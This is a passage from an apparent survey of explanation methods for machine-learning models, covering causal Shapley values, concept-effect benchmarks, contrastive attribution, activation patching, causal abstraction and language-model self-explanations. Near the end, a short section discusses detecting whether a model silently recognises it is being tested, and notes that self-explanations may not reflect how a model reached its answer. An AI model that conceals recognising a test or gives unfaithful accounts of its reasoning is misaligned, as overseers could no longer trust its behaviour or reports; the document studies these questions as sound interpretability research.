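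The choice affects even what a score of zero means. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several ways in which a feature can be irrelevant: the model's output doesn't depend on it, it has no statistical association with the outcome, it has no such association once the other features are known, leaving it out doesn't make the best possible predictions worse, or intervening on it doesn't change the outcome. In the example, the model ignores feature 2, but feature 2 still predicts the output perfectly if we don't know feature 1. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should benchmark methods against each other only if the methods address the same kind of irrelevance.

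The interventional version seems the better default for explaining why a model refused a loan, provided someone checks how the model behaves on unlikely combinations of inputs. For scientific discovery, training a different model is sometimes another option. In the gene experiment, the first model tended to pick one gene from each correlated group. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained with a different penalty spread its weight across the group, so even interventional values reflected the correlations.

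### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues propose a third version, causal Shapley values, for people who want an explanation to include the causal links between features in the world. It fills in the missing features with the values they would have if someone had set the known ones by intervention:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here "do" marks an intervention. In the example with the copied feature, the values now depend on how the two features are causally related. If feature 1 causes feature 2, or a third factor causes both, then setting feature 2 doesn't change feature 1, and the values are 2 and 0. If feature 2 causes feature 1, setting feature 2 changes the output, and the values are 1 and 1.

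Heskes and colleagues split each value into a direct effect, from changing the feature itself in the model's input, and an indirect effect, from the changes that feature causes in other features. In the last case, all the credit for feature 2 is indirect because the model never uses it. Interventional values can represent only direct effects.

Another of their examples is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. They compare two 13-degree days, one in winter and one in autumn. The interventional version explains both days identically, although 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. With invented numbers, suppose the temperature averages 10 degrees over the year, 4 in winter and 15 in autumn, and each extra degree adds 10 rentals. The model predicts 30 rentals above the average on both days.

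| Version | Winter: season | Winter: temperature | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | +30 | 0 | +30 |
| Causal | −30 | +60 | +25 | +5 |
| Causal, causes always first | −60 | +90 | +50 | −20 |

The last row comes from an asymmetric version, which considers only the orders in which causes come before their effects. It gives the season full credit for the temperature it normally brings. Heskes and colleagues think the better choice depends on context, since people often blame the first cause in a chain. But they show that the asymmetric version can be unstable. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is true. If all four combinations are equally common and the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4. If we add a causal link of zero strength from the first feature to the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, although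 the data and the model are unchanged.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to both versions in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. In the asymmetric version, a cause always comes before its effects, so it gets no credit for combining with them. In the symmetric version, some steps set an effect to its observed value without doing the same for the cause that may have produced it, which they consider incoherent. Their method assigns credit to the links in the causal diagram instead of to the features.

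All these methods require a causal diagram. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the causal effects between features from data, so any error in these estimates carries over to its scores. Rozenfeld still welcomes such methods, arguing that a method without an explicit causal diagram makes hidden causal assumptions anyway.

### Concepts in text

Shapley values require a list of features that we can switch separately. A CV written as a personal statement has no single feature for gender, which may show in a name, a pronoun or the mention of a women's football team. To measure how gender affects a model's assessment of the CV, we need to know what the text would have been if the candidate's gender had been different.

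The causal concept effect is the average change in the output when a concept C changes from c to c′ across a population:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

The individual causal concept effect is the change for one text x:

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), same background as x] − f(x)

The background is everything else that shaped the text, such as the writer's style. If f returns a probability for each class, the effect also has one number per class.

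Comparing the model's outputs for CVs with and without a master's degree would not isolate the degree's effect. If older candidates have both more degrees and more experience, the difference in outputs also includes part of the effect of age.

In 2022, no natural collection of texts included versions of its texts with one concept changed, so Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) created them for *CEBaB*. They asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing what each implied about the food, service, ambience or noise and leaving everything else alone. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" could become a review with a friendly waiter. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals, and five people rated each one from one to five stars.

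Abraham and colleagues used these pairs to compare a concept's effect on a model with its effect on people. Changing the service from bad to good raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but raised the predictions of a model based on BERT, an early language model, by 1.42. A faithful explanation of this model should give the effect as 1.42, even though the change affects the model's predictions more than people's ratings.

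They then tested how well explanation methods estimated the effects on the model. Most did worse than a simple baseline that took a different real review with the desired combination of concepts and compared the model's predictions for the two reviews.

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, got better results by having language models edit the reviews. The average error was between 0.28 and 0.32, compared with 0.52 for the best method that looked for a similar existing review. They also proposed a weaker requirement, order-faithfulness, which an explanation meets if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect.

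### How LIBERTy makes its counterfactuals

CEBaB's reference answers depend on how people choose to edit a review. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, January 2026) replaces the human editors with a structural causal model, so the computer generates both the original text and its counterfactual by the same known process.

They first write an equation for each concept. In their dataset of interviews with nurses, for example, the department is

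round(0.5 · gender + 0.4 · race + 0.4 + noise)

where 0 is family practice, 1 is intensive care, 2 is psychiatry and 3 is emergency. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, then writes a text from the concept values, along with a persona and a template that make the texts more varied and realistic. It runs without randomness, so the same instructions should always produce the same text.

To create a counterfactual, the program keeps the original's noise, persona and template, changes one concept, and recalculates every concept that depends on it. GPT-4o then writes a new text from the result. One published pair starts with a male psychiatric nurse whose race is coded 0. If the noise was 0.8, his department value was 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatry. Changing his gender to female, coded 0, removes the 0.5 and leaves 1.2, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive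 care. The nurse in the counterfactual interview is therefore a woman who works in intensive care. The effect of gender on the model's output includes the effect of the new department, much as a causal Shapley value includes indirect effects.

In the first of three datasets, a model reads the interview and predicts whether the nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work. In the second, it reads a post on a medical forum and chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. In the third, it rates job candidates from personal statements. Together the datasets contain 3,247 pairs of texts, which average more than 300 words each.

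Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on the tasks, and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. They tested eight explanation methods:

- One has another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, edit the text.
- Five look for similar existing texts that already have the new concept value. They differ in whether they measure similarity by the network's representation of the text or by its predicted concepts.
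- LEACE removes information about a concept from the model's internal values.
- ConceptSHAP divides credit among concepts with Shapley values. It only ranks concepts over a whole dataset, so it is missing from the table below.

The first measure, error distance, averages three distances between the estimated effect and the true one, which capture differences in direction, in size and in both together. A perfect method scores 0. The second, order-faithfulness, takes two concept changes and checks, for each class, whether the explanation correctly identifies which change raises that class's probability more. An explanation that is right for two classes out of three scores 2/3, and a perfect method scores 1.

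| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an untuned network | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
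| LEACE (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The averages don't show that the winning method has an advantage on one of the five explained models. Both that model and the method's own network are DeBERTa models trained on the same task. The method's error was only 0.16 for that model. For GPT-4o, it was 0.48, not far below the 0.52 for matching on concept probabilities.

### Why the ranking reversed

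Language-model edits did better than matching on CEBaB but worse on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues attribute this to CEBaB's reference answers being edits written by people. Both people and language models change a few words and leave the rest, so a method scores well on CEBaB if it edits as people do. LIBERTy's reference texts come from causal equations that the editing model has no access to, while matching uses texts generated by those same equations.

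The editing model's failure to follow a change through to other concepts can't be the whole reason its edits do worse than the two methods that match on concepts. Those methods look for a text whose other concepts are the same as in the original, so they don't follow the change through either. Explaining the causal links to the editing model also made little difference. In Toker and colleagues' results, a prompt that simply listed all the concepts had an error of 0.54, slightly better than the 0.57 for a prompt that specified which concepts should stay fixed and which might change in response. They nevertheless describe the second prompt as the best of the four.

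The rewriting may be another reason. In one published pair, the only listed concept that changes is a job candidate's socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the new statement adds that the candidate has led teams and increased client engagement. If a model rates this statement higher, LIBERTy counts the whole increase as an effect of socioeconomic status. An editor that changed only the words about the candidate's background would isolate the concept better but would appear to underestimate its effect.

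The two benchmarks therefore measure how well methods answer somewhat different questions. If a recruiter wants to know whether a stated gender alone affects the assessment of a CV, a careful edit seems the better test, despite its poor score on LIBERTy. Matching is better for estimating an effect that includes the usual consequences of a change, but it needs a collection of similar texts with known concepts.

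### What the synthetic text limits

Toker and colleagues don't claim that their equations describe real nurses, patients or job candidates. They argue that the equations don't need to, because an explanation has to be faithful to the model, whatever the model has learned. This is right for the texts in the benchmark, where anyone can run the model on both versions. But the methods that perform best there may not perform best on texts written by people, in which concepts may be less explicit and the causes are unknown.

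The texts also don't always express the intended concepts. Thirteen people checked a sample and found that the texts stated or implied 94.2% of the concept values, but only 84.7% in the personal statements. If a text never mentions a concept, changing that concept can't affect the model in the intended way.

The benchmark also measures how strongly each model responds to a concept. GPT-4o responded less to gender and age in the personal statements than the three trained models did, but it responded more strongly to race in the nurse interviews than any other model. These results only partly support Toker and colleagues' claim that GPT-4o responds weakly to demographic concepts, which they suggest is because its developers trained it to.

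Finally, they ranked the concepts by their average effect over a whole dataset. For GPT-4o's assessments of job candidates, the top three were work experience, education and race. The best matching method listed age instead of race, and the language-model edits listed socioeconomic status. An auditor who relied on either list would have missed the effect of race.

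## Explaining an output from the network's internal values

The methods described so far change a model's input and record the effect on its output. Anyone with access to the network's internals can also read the intermediate values it computes, change some of them, and let the computation continue. They can therefore study the mechanism as well as the behaviour, although the effect of changing an internal value is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it may seem.

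Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the output of earlier layers. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. If one token's logit is 3.5 higher than another's, the first token is e^3.5, or about 33, times as probable.

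### Subtracting the foil's logit

Suppose that two words in a prompt affect the logits of the fact and the foil as follows.

| | Effect on the fact's logit | Effect on the foil's logit | Fact minus foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Word B | +0.2 | −1 | 1.2 |

Word A contributes most to the model producing the fact, because it adds 3 to the fact's logit while word B adds 0.2. But word A doesn't explain why the model produced the fact rather than the foil, because it raises both logits equally and leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Word B multiplies that ratio by e^1.2, or about 3.3, mostly by lowering the foil's logit. Word A could still be the best explanation of why the model chose the fact over a different foil, one whose logit it doesn't raise.

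Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied this subtraction to three existing ways of scoring the tokens in a prompt. Each uses the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. If xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and q is a logit, the contrastive gradient is

gᵢ = ∇ₓᵢ (q_fact − q_foil)

It gives the rate at which the logit difference changes as each number in the embedding changes slightly. The three scores are:

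- **Gradient norm**, which adds up the absolute values of the numbers in gᵢ. It doesn't show whether the token favours the fact or the foil.
- **Gradient × input**, which multiplies each number in gᵢ by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the results. A positive score favours the fact.
- **Erasure**, which sets the embedding to zero and measures how far the logit difference falls. This requires another run of the model for every token.

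In one of Yin and Neubig's examples, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Without a foil, gradient × input gives the most weight to "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". With "crying" as the foil, "dog" stands out, and with "walking" as the foil, "stop" stands out.

These scores don't divide up the output as Shapley values do. We can treat the refused applicant's score of 9.5 as the logit for refusal and the cut-off of 6 as the logit for approval. Gradient × input then gives 4 to the short history, 4 to the high card use, 3 to the late payment and 2.5 to the inquiries. These add up to 13.5 rather than 9.5, because the joint penalty counts in full for both features that produce it. Subtracting the foil's logit changes none of the four scores, since the logit for approval is the same for every applicant.

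### Early evidence for contrastive gradients

Yin and Neubig first tested whether the scores picked out the words that should matter grammatically. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the ungrammatical version with "herself", where the important word is "teenagers". Across twelve kinds of grammatical contrast, the contrastive scores generally ranked the important word higher than the ordinary scores did, and the ordinary scores didn't always do better than random numbers. For most methods, the advantage was larger when the important word was further from the prediction.

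This is mainly evidence of plausibility, because Yin and Neubig decided in advance which word ought to matter. A model might choose "themselves" for some other reason, and a faithful explanation would then fail the test.

They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability. The students saw either one of four kinds of explanation or none, and gave 4,000 answers in total.

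| Explanation shown | All answers correct | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% |

Adding the foil improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for both methods. The difference was statistically significant, but the students still did little better than chance when the model had made a mistake, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

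### Keeping only what separates the fact from the foil

A year earlier, Jacovi and colleagues had put the contrast inside the network. The last layer of a classifier computes each logit by multiplying a vector of activations h by a vector of weights for that class. The difference between two logits is therefore

w_fact · h − w_foil · h = u · h, where u = w_fact − w_foil

Only the part of h that lies along u affects this difference. Jacovi and colleagues keep that part and discard the rest:

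C(h) = (u · h / u · u) u

Suppose a network that classifies biographies has only two activations in its last layer, one for medical words and one for words about teeth. A dentist's biography gives h = (3, 1). The weights are (1, 1) for "dentist", (1, −1) for "surgeon" and (−1, 0) for "accountant", so the logits are 4, 2 and −3.

With "surgeon" as the foil, u is (0, 2) and C(h) is (0, 1). The medical activation in C(h) is 0, and the difference between the logits is still 2. With "accountant" as the foil, u is (2, 1) and C(h) is (2.8, 1.4). The medical activation is the larger component of C(h), and the difference between the logits is still 7.

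Jacovi and colleagues applied the removal method from their word-overlap study, described earlier, to a model that assigns biographies to 27 professions. Removing information about gender from h reduced the probability share of "paralegal" against "attorney" by 0.804. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men. For "nurse" against "physician", the reduction was only 0.084, although the share of men also differed greatly between those two professions.

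The first figure is strong evidence that the model used gender, or something closely tied to it, to tell paralegals from attorneys. It doesn't show which of the two the model used, because the procedure removes every direction in h from which a linear classifier can predict gender, and some of those directions may also carry other information. A result near zero would be harder to interpret, because the method examines only the last layer, and the network could have used the concept in an earlier layer and no longer represent it in the last.

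### Later tests of contrastive scores

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, found that adding a foil often makes little difference to a classifier's explanation. On film reviews labelled positive or negative, the contrastive and ordinary scores were almost identical, which makes sense because evidence for one label is usually evidence against the other. On biographies from five medical professions, the rank correlation between the two kinds of score was about 0.9 for RoBERTa and 0.75 for GPT-2, but only 0.38 to 0.62 for T5, which writes its answer as text. Eberle and colleagues suggest that contrastive explanations are most useful for models that generate text, which fits Yin and Neubig's results.

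They also asked people to mark the words that showed why someone was, say, a nurse, or a nurse rather than a physician. When given a foil, such as physician, people marked four words on average instead of eight. Yet the models' contrastive explanations matched these choices no better than the ordinary ones did.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested faithfulness in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* by hiding the 10% of tokens with the highest contrastive scores and having a second language model fill the gaps so as to produce the foil. If the prediction didn't change, they hid another 10%, up to half the text. A more faithful method should need fewer changes. They used a second model because deleting words can create text unlike what the first model normally receives.

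For a version of the Gemma-2b model trained on film reviews, choosing tokens by the contrastive gradient norm required changing 32% to 36% of them, compared with 44% to 46% when choosing at random. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did about as well as random choice. On a general-purpose version of Gemma, the gradient norm's advantage shrank to a few percentage points, and no method consistently beat random choice on news articles.

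Every method in this experiment was contrastive, so the results don't show whether the foil helped. The contrastive version of KernelSHAP rescales the scores for fact and foil separately before subtracting them. In the example of words A and B, this would leave word A with 0.05 and word B with 0.38, so the scores of a word that affects both logits equally no longer cancel exactly. This may have contributed to KernelSHAP's poor result.

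The method is also hard to apply to mistakes that models make in ordinary use. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the first wrong token in each failed answer (the fact) and a token to replace it (the foil). They kept a case only if inserting the foil led to a correct answer and the model had clearly preferred the fact. This left 17% of the failures on tasks for AI agents, about 20% on coding and on following instructions, and 41% on mathematics.

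For the remaining cases, they used a method that passes the logit difference backwards through the network and divides it among the activations in each layer. In one case, the prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without any commas, and the smallest Qwen3 model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction did not make the comma any less likely in this model, but it clearly did in a larger version.

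Two of the researchers judged that the input scores alone could explain most failures outside mathematics. Many failures in mathematics remained unexplained even after they traced the scores through the layers. For instance, one model continued "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" with 0 instead of 1. The words of the prompt do little to explain such a mistake, because the error presumably lies in how the network calculated the power.

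### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value it has for a different input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that knows where famous landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations of one component, such as a layer.
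2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome", and record the difference between the logits of "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the component's activations with the saved ones. Let the rest of the network continue from there, and measure the logit difference again.

If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are. The logit difference also shows partial effects. If the difference falls from 3.5 to 1.75, the patch has removed half of the model's preference for "Rome", although "Rome" is still the answer. A fall of more than 100% means the preference has reversed.

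The second prompt acts as a foil, and the choice of foil determines what the experiment can find. A component that signals that the next word should be a city has much the same activations for both landmarks, so copying them across changes little. Pairing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Eiffel Tower is made of" could reveal that component. Tan and colleagues point out that a suitable pair for a real failure is often hard to construct.

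In the loan model, for example, replacing the refused applicant's joint penalty with the one from an applicant with low card use changes it from 4 to 0 and produces an approval. Using the penalty from an applicant with a short history, high card use and no other marks changes nothing, even though the penalty plays the same role in the refusal, because it is 4 in both records.

A component can also matter even if patching it has no effect, just as removing only the late payment doesn't change the refusal because the inquiries are still enough to cause it. Language models can contain similar backups, and Makelov and colleagues note that these may become active only when researchers disable another component.

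### Causal abstraction

Patching a single component shows that it affects the output, but not what it computes. Causal abstraction tests a complete hypothesis about the computation. Researchers write down a simple causal model, match each of its variables with some of the network's internal values, and make the same replacement in both, which is called an interchange intervention. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) measures success by interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of replacements for which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts.

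We can test whether the second bank's two checks describe the points model. The first check, for a short history and high card use, corresponds to the joint penalty. The second, for a late payment or many inquiries, corresponds to the total points from those two features. To test the first check, we choose two of the sixteen records and copy the joint penalty from one to the other in the points model. We then copy the answer to the first check between the same two records in the second bank's program, and compare the decisions. We test the second check the same way. For both checks, the decisions match for all 256 ordered pairs of records.

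The two checks are therefore a correct description of the points model at this level of detail, which leaves out the points themselves.

The test can also reject a hypothesis that fits the model's behaviour perfectly. For example, a third program could first check whether the applicant has a short history together with a late payment or many inquiries, then refuse the loan if the answer is "yes" and card use is high. It would make the same decisions as the other two on all sixteen records. Suppose we match its first check with the joint penalty, and copy the values of both from an applicant with only a short history and high card use to the refused applicant. The third program's check changes to "no", so it approves the loan, but the joint penalty stays at 4, so the points model still refuses.

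### When any match is allowed

We can reject the third program only if we limit what counts as a match. The points model starts with all four facts about the applicant, so if a match can use any function of those facts, we can calculate the third program's first check directly from them. To change the check's answer, we replace the record with any other that has the new answer and the same card use. The points model then processes an ordinary record, on which it always agrees with the third program, so the third program passes every test. Because the matching procedure computes the check itself, the third program can pass even if nothing in the points model resembles it.

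Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this problem is general. Under assumptions they argue are reasonable, unrestricted matching can align any neural network with any algorithm. In their experiments, matching reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, although these models couldn't do the task. They conclude that researchers learn little from causal abstraction unless they also assume something about how networks store information.

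Researchers usually assume that a network represents a feature as a direction in its activations, meaning a fixed weighted combination of them. Distributed alignment search, developed by several of the researchers who replied to Makelov and colleagues, uses training to look for such directions. Limiting the search to directions rules out matches that rely on an arbitrary calculation, but the method can then miss information that the network stores in another way.

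### Directions the network does not normally use

Makelov and colleagues show that an intervention can mislead even when it changes only one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from input A to input B along v gives

patched activations = act_B + (v · act_A − v · act_B) v

Their simplest example is a network that returns its input x. It has three hidden activations, (x, 0, x), and calculates the output as

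0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first activation never affects the output. The second could affect it but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

If we run the network on an input of 1 and patch in the third activation from an input of 5, the hidden values become (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5, as expected. If we instead patch along the direction that combines the first two activations equally, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Because the first activation differs between the two inputs, this patch also makes the second activation nonzero. Judged only by the output, this direction seems to carry the input through the network, although the network doesn't normally use it for that.

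Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2. They gave it sentences that mention Mary and John and then end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that the network uses the positions of the two names to avoid repeating "John". Makelov and colleagues trained one direction to carry this information in a layer that seemed to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders to try to make the model answer "John". The table shows the average fall in the logit difference between the two names.

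| What was patched | Single layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the single layer, the disconnected part cannot affect anything later in the network, so removing it should make no difference, but doing so eliminated most of the effect. Patching the entire layer even made the correct answer slightly more likely. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, although its disconnected part is only an approximation based on the three components that do most of the name copying.

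In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction that had an even stronger effect. This seems the most telling result, because a layer with random weights has learned nothing about names. They also found misleading directions that changed a model's recall of facts, for example changing the Eiffel Tower's location from "Paris" to "Rome".

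### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as a real part of how networks work. They argue first that the proposed check also rejects good explanations. In the small network, the third activation actually carries the input. Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, not to 5, so the check would reject the correct direction.

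This calculation uses a vector shorter than 1, but Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a direction of length 1. If we rescale the vector to that length, the output is 5 again, so the correct direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part and rescaling it leaves the same vector. This network outputs a single number, and only one direction in the hidden activations can affect it. The example therefore illustrates how a misleading patch works, but we can't use it to test whether the check detects one.

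Their second argument concerns GPT-2, which normally gets more than 90% of these sentences right. The direction in the single layer made it choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues treat this as a failure to find anything, and report accuracies of around 85% in their own study of another model. Makelov and colleagues answer that networks often spread a signal over several components, so a component matters if changing it removes almost half of the model's preference, even if the answer rarely changes.

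Both sides accept that patching these directions changes the output, but they disagree about whether a path that the network doesn't normally use should count as part of its mechanism. It may well count for someone who wants to control the model, but it doesn't explain why the model gave its original answer, because the path was inactive then. A successful intervention therefore doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, and it needs support from other evidence, such as the result of patching the whole component or an account of which earlier components put the information there.

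### Several explanations that pass the same test

Even without misleading directions, the evidence may support more than one explanation. Wu and colleagues give the example of a network that calculates x − x + x. Either the first or the third term alone would return the input. Each is therefore a circuit, a part of the network that is enough to reproduce its behaviour. A test of sufficiency cannot show that either one is the real source of the output.

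Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and different interpretations of a single circuit. Several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match several parts of it.

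How serious this is depends on what an explanation claims. The refused loan has two minimal sufficient sets of marks, and both correctly explain what was enough for a refusal. Similarly, two circuits can each be enough to produce an output, and the explanations conflict only if someone presents one circuit as the only mechanism. Méloux and colleagues consider the practical reply that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That seems reasonable for an engineer repairing a fault, but it is less reassuring for an auditor who disables one circuit and assumes that the behaviour has gone.

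### Describing activations in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares intervention with a newer way of checking explanations. Its example of intervention comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would probably not have had this effect if the original feature had not represented the state.

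The answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, but the features came from a second network that Lindsey and colleagues had trained to imitate it in a more readable form. The explanation therefore depends partly on how good the imitation is. Work like this takes a lot of effort for each prompt, so a less laborious method is attractive.

Natural language autoencoders, introduced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic in 2026, describe activations in ordinary English. They consist of two modified copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the vector accurately. If h is the original vector, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average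 vector, the score is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Reconstructions for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8. The verbalizer describes one activation vector from one layer, so its output differs from a self-explanation, which a model writes about its own answer.

Šekrst and Geld argue that this score measures whether a description identifies the activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. For example, a description might say that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can recover the activation from the first claim alone, the second could be false without lowering the score.

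Suppose the loan model's joint penalty is described as "a penalty of 4 for short history and high card use, which makes approval more likely". A reconstructor can recover the value 4 exactly from this description, even though the description is wrong about the penalty's effect.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims to test how much each contributes to the score. Deleting true claims about the input text damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the score has some connection with truth. But false claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated ones, and false claims did not become rarer during training. Šekrst and Geld infer that the score rewards closeness to the right content. The test covered only claims about the text, so it doesn't show how claims about what the model is doing affect the score.

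The best evidence for the descriptions does not depend on the reconstruction score. When Claude was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the verbalizer described a plan to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, the descriptions suggested that a model was treating an English speaker as Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data with translated prompts but untranslated responses.

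Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld agree, but object that such checks are weakest where people most want to use the method. One such use is detecting whether a model has recognised, without saying so, that it is being tested. When the researchers made prompts more realistic, and when they compared tests with ordinary use, the descriptions changed as expected. This shows that something inside the model differs between the two situations, but the difference could be a belief about being tested or a response to artificial wording.

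Šekrst and Geld offer a conceptual argument and no new experiment, so they don't show how often the descriptions are wrong. They do propose a practical test, in which researchers edit the part of a description about what the activation does, then reconstruct the activation from the edited description. If the vector stays the same, the score doesn't support that part. If the vector changes, researchers add the difference to the model's activations, as in the rhyming experiment, and see whether the model behaves as the edited description predicts. This test would expose many false descriptions, but it has the weakness Makelov and colleagues identified, since the added vector may change the output through a path that was inactive when the model gave its original answer.

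## Asking a language model to explain its own output

A much easier way to get an explanation in words is to ask the language model for one. A self-explanation takes one more question, requires no access to the network's internals, and can be a list of important words, a paragraph of reasons or an edited input. But language models learn from text in which people often give reasons, so a model may write a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, as may the network described earlier that imitates people's explanations.

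### Predict, edit and judge again

Counterfactual self-explanations are the easiest kind to test, because they make a definite claim about what the model would do. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model reads an input and gives an answer.
2. Someone asks the model to edit the input so that it would have given a different answer.
3. The model reads the edited input in a new conversation and answers again.

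The edit is valid if the model's last answer is the one the edit was meant to produce. CELL can test many edits, but the model gets one attempt and has to predict its own response.

Suppose a language model decides on loans exactly as the points model does, and refuses the applicant with all four marks. If we ask it for an edit that would have led to approval, it might remove the late payment. When we submit the edited application in a new conversation, it scores 6.5 and the model refuses it, so the explanation was false.

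The new conversation matters because a language model's reply depends on all the text in its context, including the earlier conversation. If the model judges the edited application in the original conversation, its context also contains the request for an application it would approve and its own reply with the edited version. It may then approve the application only because approval is consistent with that reply. The explanation is supposed to describe how the model treats real applicants, whose applications will be judged without that conversation.

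Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested how seven models judged their own edits with and without the earlier conversation in context. One task was to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Mistral Small judged that 99% of its edits had the intended result when it had the conversation in context, but only 53% when it didn't. For the larger of two Llama models, the figures were 99% and 67%. The difference was reversed for the same Llama model on a set of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, where it accepted 77% of its edits with the conversation and 90% without it.

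The models did worst on school arithmetic. In one problem, someone fills a box with sweets in several steps, and the final weight is 16 pounds. When asked to change the problem so that its answer would be 25, the Llama model changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, and the model answered 26 in a new conversation. Most of the models produced valid edits for less than 10% of these problems.

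### Valid edits and minimal edits

A valid edit can still be a poor explanation. The loan model could clear all four marks from the application and correctly predict that it would then approve the loan, but the applicant would learn almost nothing about why it was refused. To measure how much larger an edit is than necessary, we need to know the smallest edit that would have changed the decision, which is usually impossible for free text.

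*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* avoids this problem by using tasks small enough to list every possible input. In the income task, the model sees only a person's age and level of education, and 80 ages and 24 levels make 1,920 possible people. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, about all of them, so they knew exactly where each model's answers changed. They did the same for house prices, with 1,600 possible houses, and heart disease, with 1,936 possible patients.

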